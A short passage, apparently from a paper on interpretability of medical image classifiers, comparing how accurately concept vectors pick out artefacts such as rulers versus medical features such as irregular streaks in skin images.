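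Nicolson and colleagues similarly found that some concepts in skin images were harder than others. Vectors for rulers, dark corners and dark borders were 80% to 90% accurate, while those for medical concepts such as irregular streaks reached only 60% to 75%. They suspect that the first group is easier to recognise. Planted colours and letter tags are more like rulers than irregular streaks, so success with them is better evidence that a method can detect obvious artefacts than that it can detect subtle medical signs.
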